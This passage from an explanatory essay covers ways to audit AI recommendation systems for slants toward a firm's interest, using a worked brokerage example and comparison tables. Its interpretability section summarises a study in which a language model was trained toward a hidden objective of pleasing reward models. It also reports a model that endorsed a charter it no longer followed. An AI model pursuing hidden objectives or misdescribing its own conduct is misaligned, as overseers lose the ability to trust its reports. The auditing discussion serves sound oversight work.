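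All these searches keep the records and the target fixed, so the hospital program would still have predicted cost no matter how many times it was retrained.

### What the customer and the firm each get

The SEC's method for checking opaque systems is broader because it compares the results for the investor and for the firm with those each would get under "alternative specifications of the technology". An alternative specification can have a different target, so this comparison can reveal slants that retraining alone would miss.

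Suppose a brokerage's program recommends one of two funds for $10,000 of savings. The house fund costs the customer $90 a year and earns the firm $50. A rival's fund costs $40 and earns the firm $10. Before fees, both perform equally well, except that a fifth of customers gain an extra $100 a year from a tax advantage of the house fund. Those customers are $50 better off with the house fund, and everyone else is $50 worse off. The brokerage builds three alternatives and runs all four versions on the same customers, with these invented results:

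| Version | Customers advised to buy the house fund | Of these, customers it suits | Firm's revenue per customer | Customer's average gain over always buying the rival's fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current: predicts purchases | 90% | 20% of all customers | $46.00 | −$25.00 |
| Predicts purchases, fee data deleted | 88% | 20% of all customers | $45.20 | −$24.00 |
| Predicts acceptance per pitch | 50% | 15% of all customers | $30.00 | −$10.00 |
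| Predicts customers' returns after fees | 25% | 18% of all customers | $20.00 | +$5.50 |

Compared with the last version, the current one earns the firm $26 more per customer and leaves the customer $30.50 worse off. That is strong evidence of a slant, and the brokerage can find it without knowing which variable or old sales habit is responsible. The SEC also suggested running a system with and without a suspect factor to see whether the factor acts as a proxy for the firm's interests. Here, that test would find no problem with the fee data even though the program is slanted.

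In this comparison, the customer's result replaces accuracy and the firm's revenue replaces the racial gap. The firm can't count its own revenue as part of the purpose an alternative has to serve, because then no version that earned it less would qualify.

Fund advice is easier to test than lending in one respect, because a fund's performance is on record even for customers who didn't buy it, while a refused applicant has no repayments to examine. But past performance is very noisy. If the difference between two funds' annual returns has a standard deviation of five percentage points, it takes about 400 years of returns to detect a true difference of half a point. Adding customers doesn't help, because they all hold the same two funds. The brokerage should therefore compare what it knows in advance, such as fees, taxes and risk.

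The alternatives must also differ in their training target or data. If all four versions had learned to predict purchases from the same sales records, all four would have favoured the house fund, and the current one would have looked normal. A brokerage that licenses a chatbot can't change its training target, but it can vary the instructions and product documents it supplies and compare the results in the same way. The SEC noted that systems that keep learning can magnify small biases over time, so the firm would have to repeat the comparison.

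### Looking inside the model

None of these comparisons shows how a model arrives at its recommendations. Interpretability research tries to work this out from the model's internal calculations. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Anthropic tested how well such research can expose a hidden objective. Researchers taught a language model which behaviours reward models score highly, then trained it to behave that way, including odd habits such as adding chocolate to recipes. Four teams investigated the model without knowing how it had been trained. Three discovered the objective, using methods that included identifying recognisable concepts in the model's internal activity and searching its training data. The fourth team could only question the model and did not find the objective.

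This is encouraging for makers but discouraging for deployers, most of whom are in the same position as the fourth team. The three successful teams had both the training data and the model's internals, so their success doesn't show how much they could have learned from the internals alone.

A planted objective is also easier to find than an accidental slant. The researchers had trained one objective into the model, so they could tell the teams whether their answer was right. A slant from unchosen data may consist of thousands of small weights that happen to push the output in the same direction, with no single concept behind them. A search of the model that ranked the house fund first would find nothing that represented the firm's revenue, because the model never used it. Internal evidence is more useful when a slant depends on a recognisable concept, as in Cook and Kazinnik's experiment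 with college names.

Reading a model's stated reasons is much easier, and sometimes they reveal an influence, as in one run of the Claude Code experiment. But a model's account of itself can be wrong. In Baines and colleagues' experiment, a model still endorsed the charter it had largely stopped following. The explanatory features that the SEC suggested are therefore risky if the explanation is only more text from the same model. For example, a chatbot that recommends trading slightly too often can give a sensible reason for each recommendation.

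The table compares the tests in this section and the preceding one. Skewed records are data like the brokers' uneven pitches. A misplaced target is a substitute for the intended one, such as cost used in place of illness. Later training includes training on users' approval.

| Test | Skewed records | Proxies | Misplaced target | Later training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw comparison of outcomes | Shows a gap, not its cause | Shows a gap, not its cause | Shows a gap, not its cause | Shows a gap, not its cause |
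| Comparison of similar cases | Only if the measure of merit is sound | Yes, unless it controls for the proxy | Not if it controls for the same target | Yes, with a sound measure of merit |
| Paired test | Only if the slant follows the changed detail | Only if the tester changes the proxy | Only if the slant follows the changed detail | Yes, for reactions to names or a stated identity |
| Same cases for every firm | Yes, if the cases are realistic | Yes, if the cases keep real correlations | Only with a separate measure of merit | Yes, unless the system recognises the test |
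| Reference model | Not if it learned from similar records | Not if it relies on the same proxies | Only if its target differs | Only if its later training differs |
| Coefficient shift | No | Yes, for single variables | No | No |
| Proxy capacity | No | Shows what a variable could reveal | No | No |
| Retraining with the same data and target | No | Can find versions that rely on them less | No | Only if it repeats that stage |
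| Alternative specifications | If one version uses other records | If one version leaves them out | If one version has a better target | If one version omits that stage |
| Internal workings | Rarely | If they match a recognisable concept | Rarely | Has exposed a planted objective |
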